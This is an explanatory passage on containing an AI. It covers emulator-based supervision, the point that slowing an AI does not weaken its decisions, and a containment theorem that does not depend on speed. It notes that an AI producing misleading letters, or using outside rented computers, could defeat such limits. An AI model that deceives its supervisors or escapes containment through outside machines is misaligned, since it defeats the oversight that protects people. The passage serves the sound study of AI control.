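Engineers could instead run the AI inside an emulator, which slows the AI down and lets them pause it, copy it and inspect every bit. They could give a copy some input and see what it does before deciding whether to give the original the same input. But the emulator needs more memory than the AI uses, so the engineers have removed the capacity gap by giving the supervisor the larger machine, as step 3 would suggest. Someone still has to judge whether the copy's behavior is harmful.

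Slowing an AI also doesn't make its decisions worse. A misleading letter is just as misleading whether it took a second or a week to write. Better methods can make up for lost speed. To find duplicates among a million records, a program that compares every pair needs about 500 billion comparisons. A program that sorts the records first needs about 20 million, so it would finish sooner even on a computer 1,000 times slower.

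The containment theorem also doesn't depend on speed, since whether $T$ ever stops doesn't depend on how fast it runs. A slow clock does limit how much the AI can do by a given date. At 1 million steps per second, an AI that is switched off after a day can take at most 86.4 billion steps. This limit holds only if the AI can't use other computers, such as a faster machine rented over the internet.
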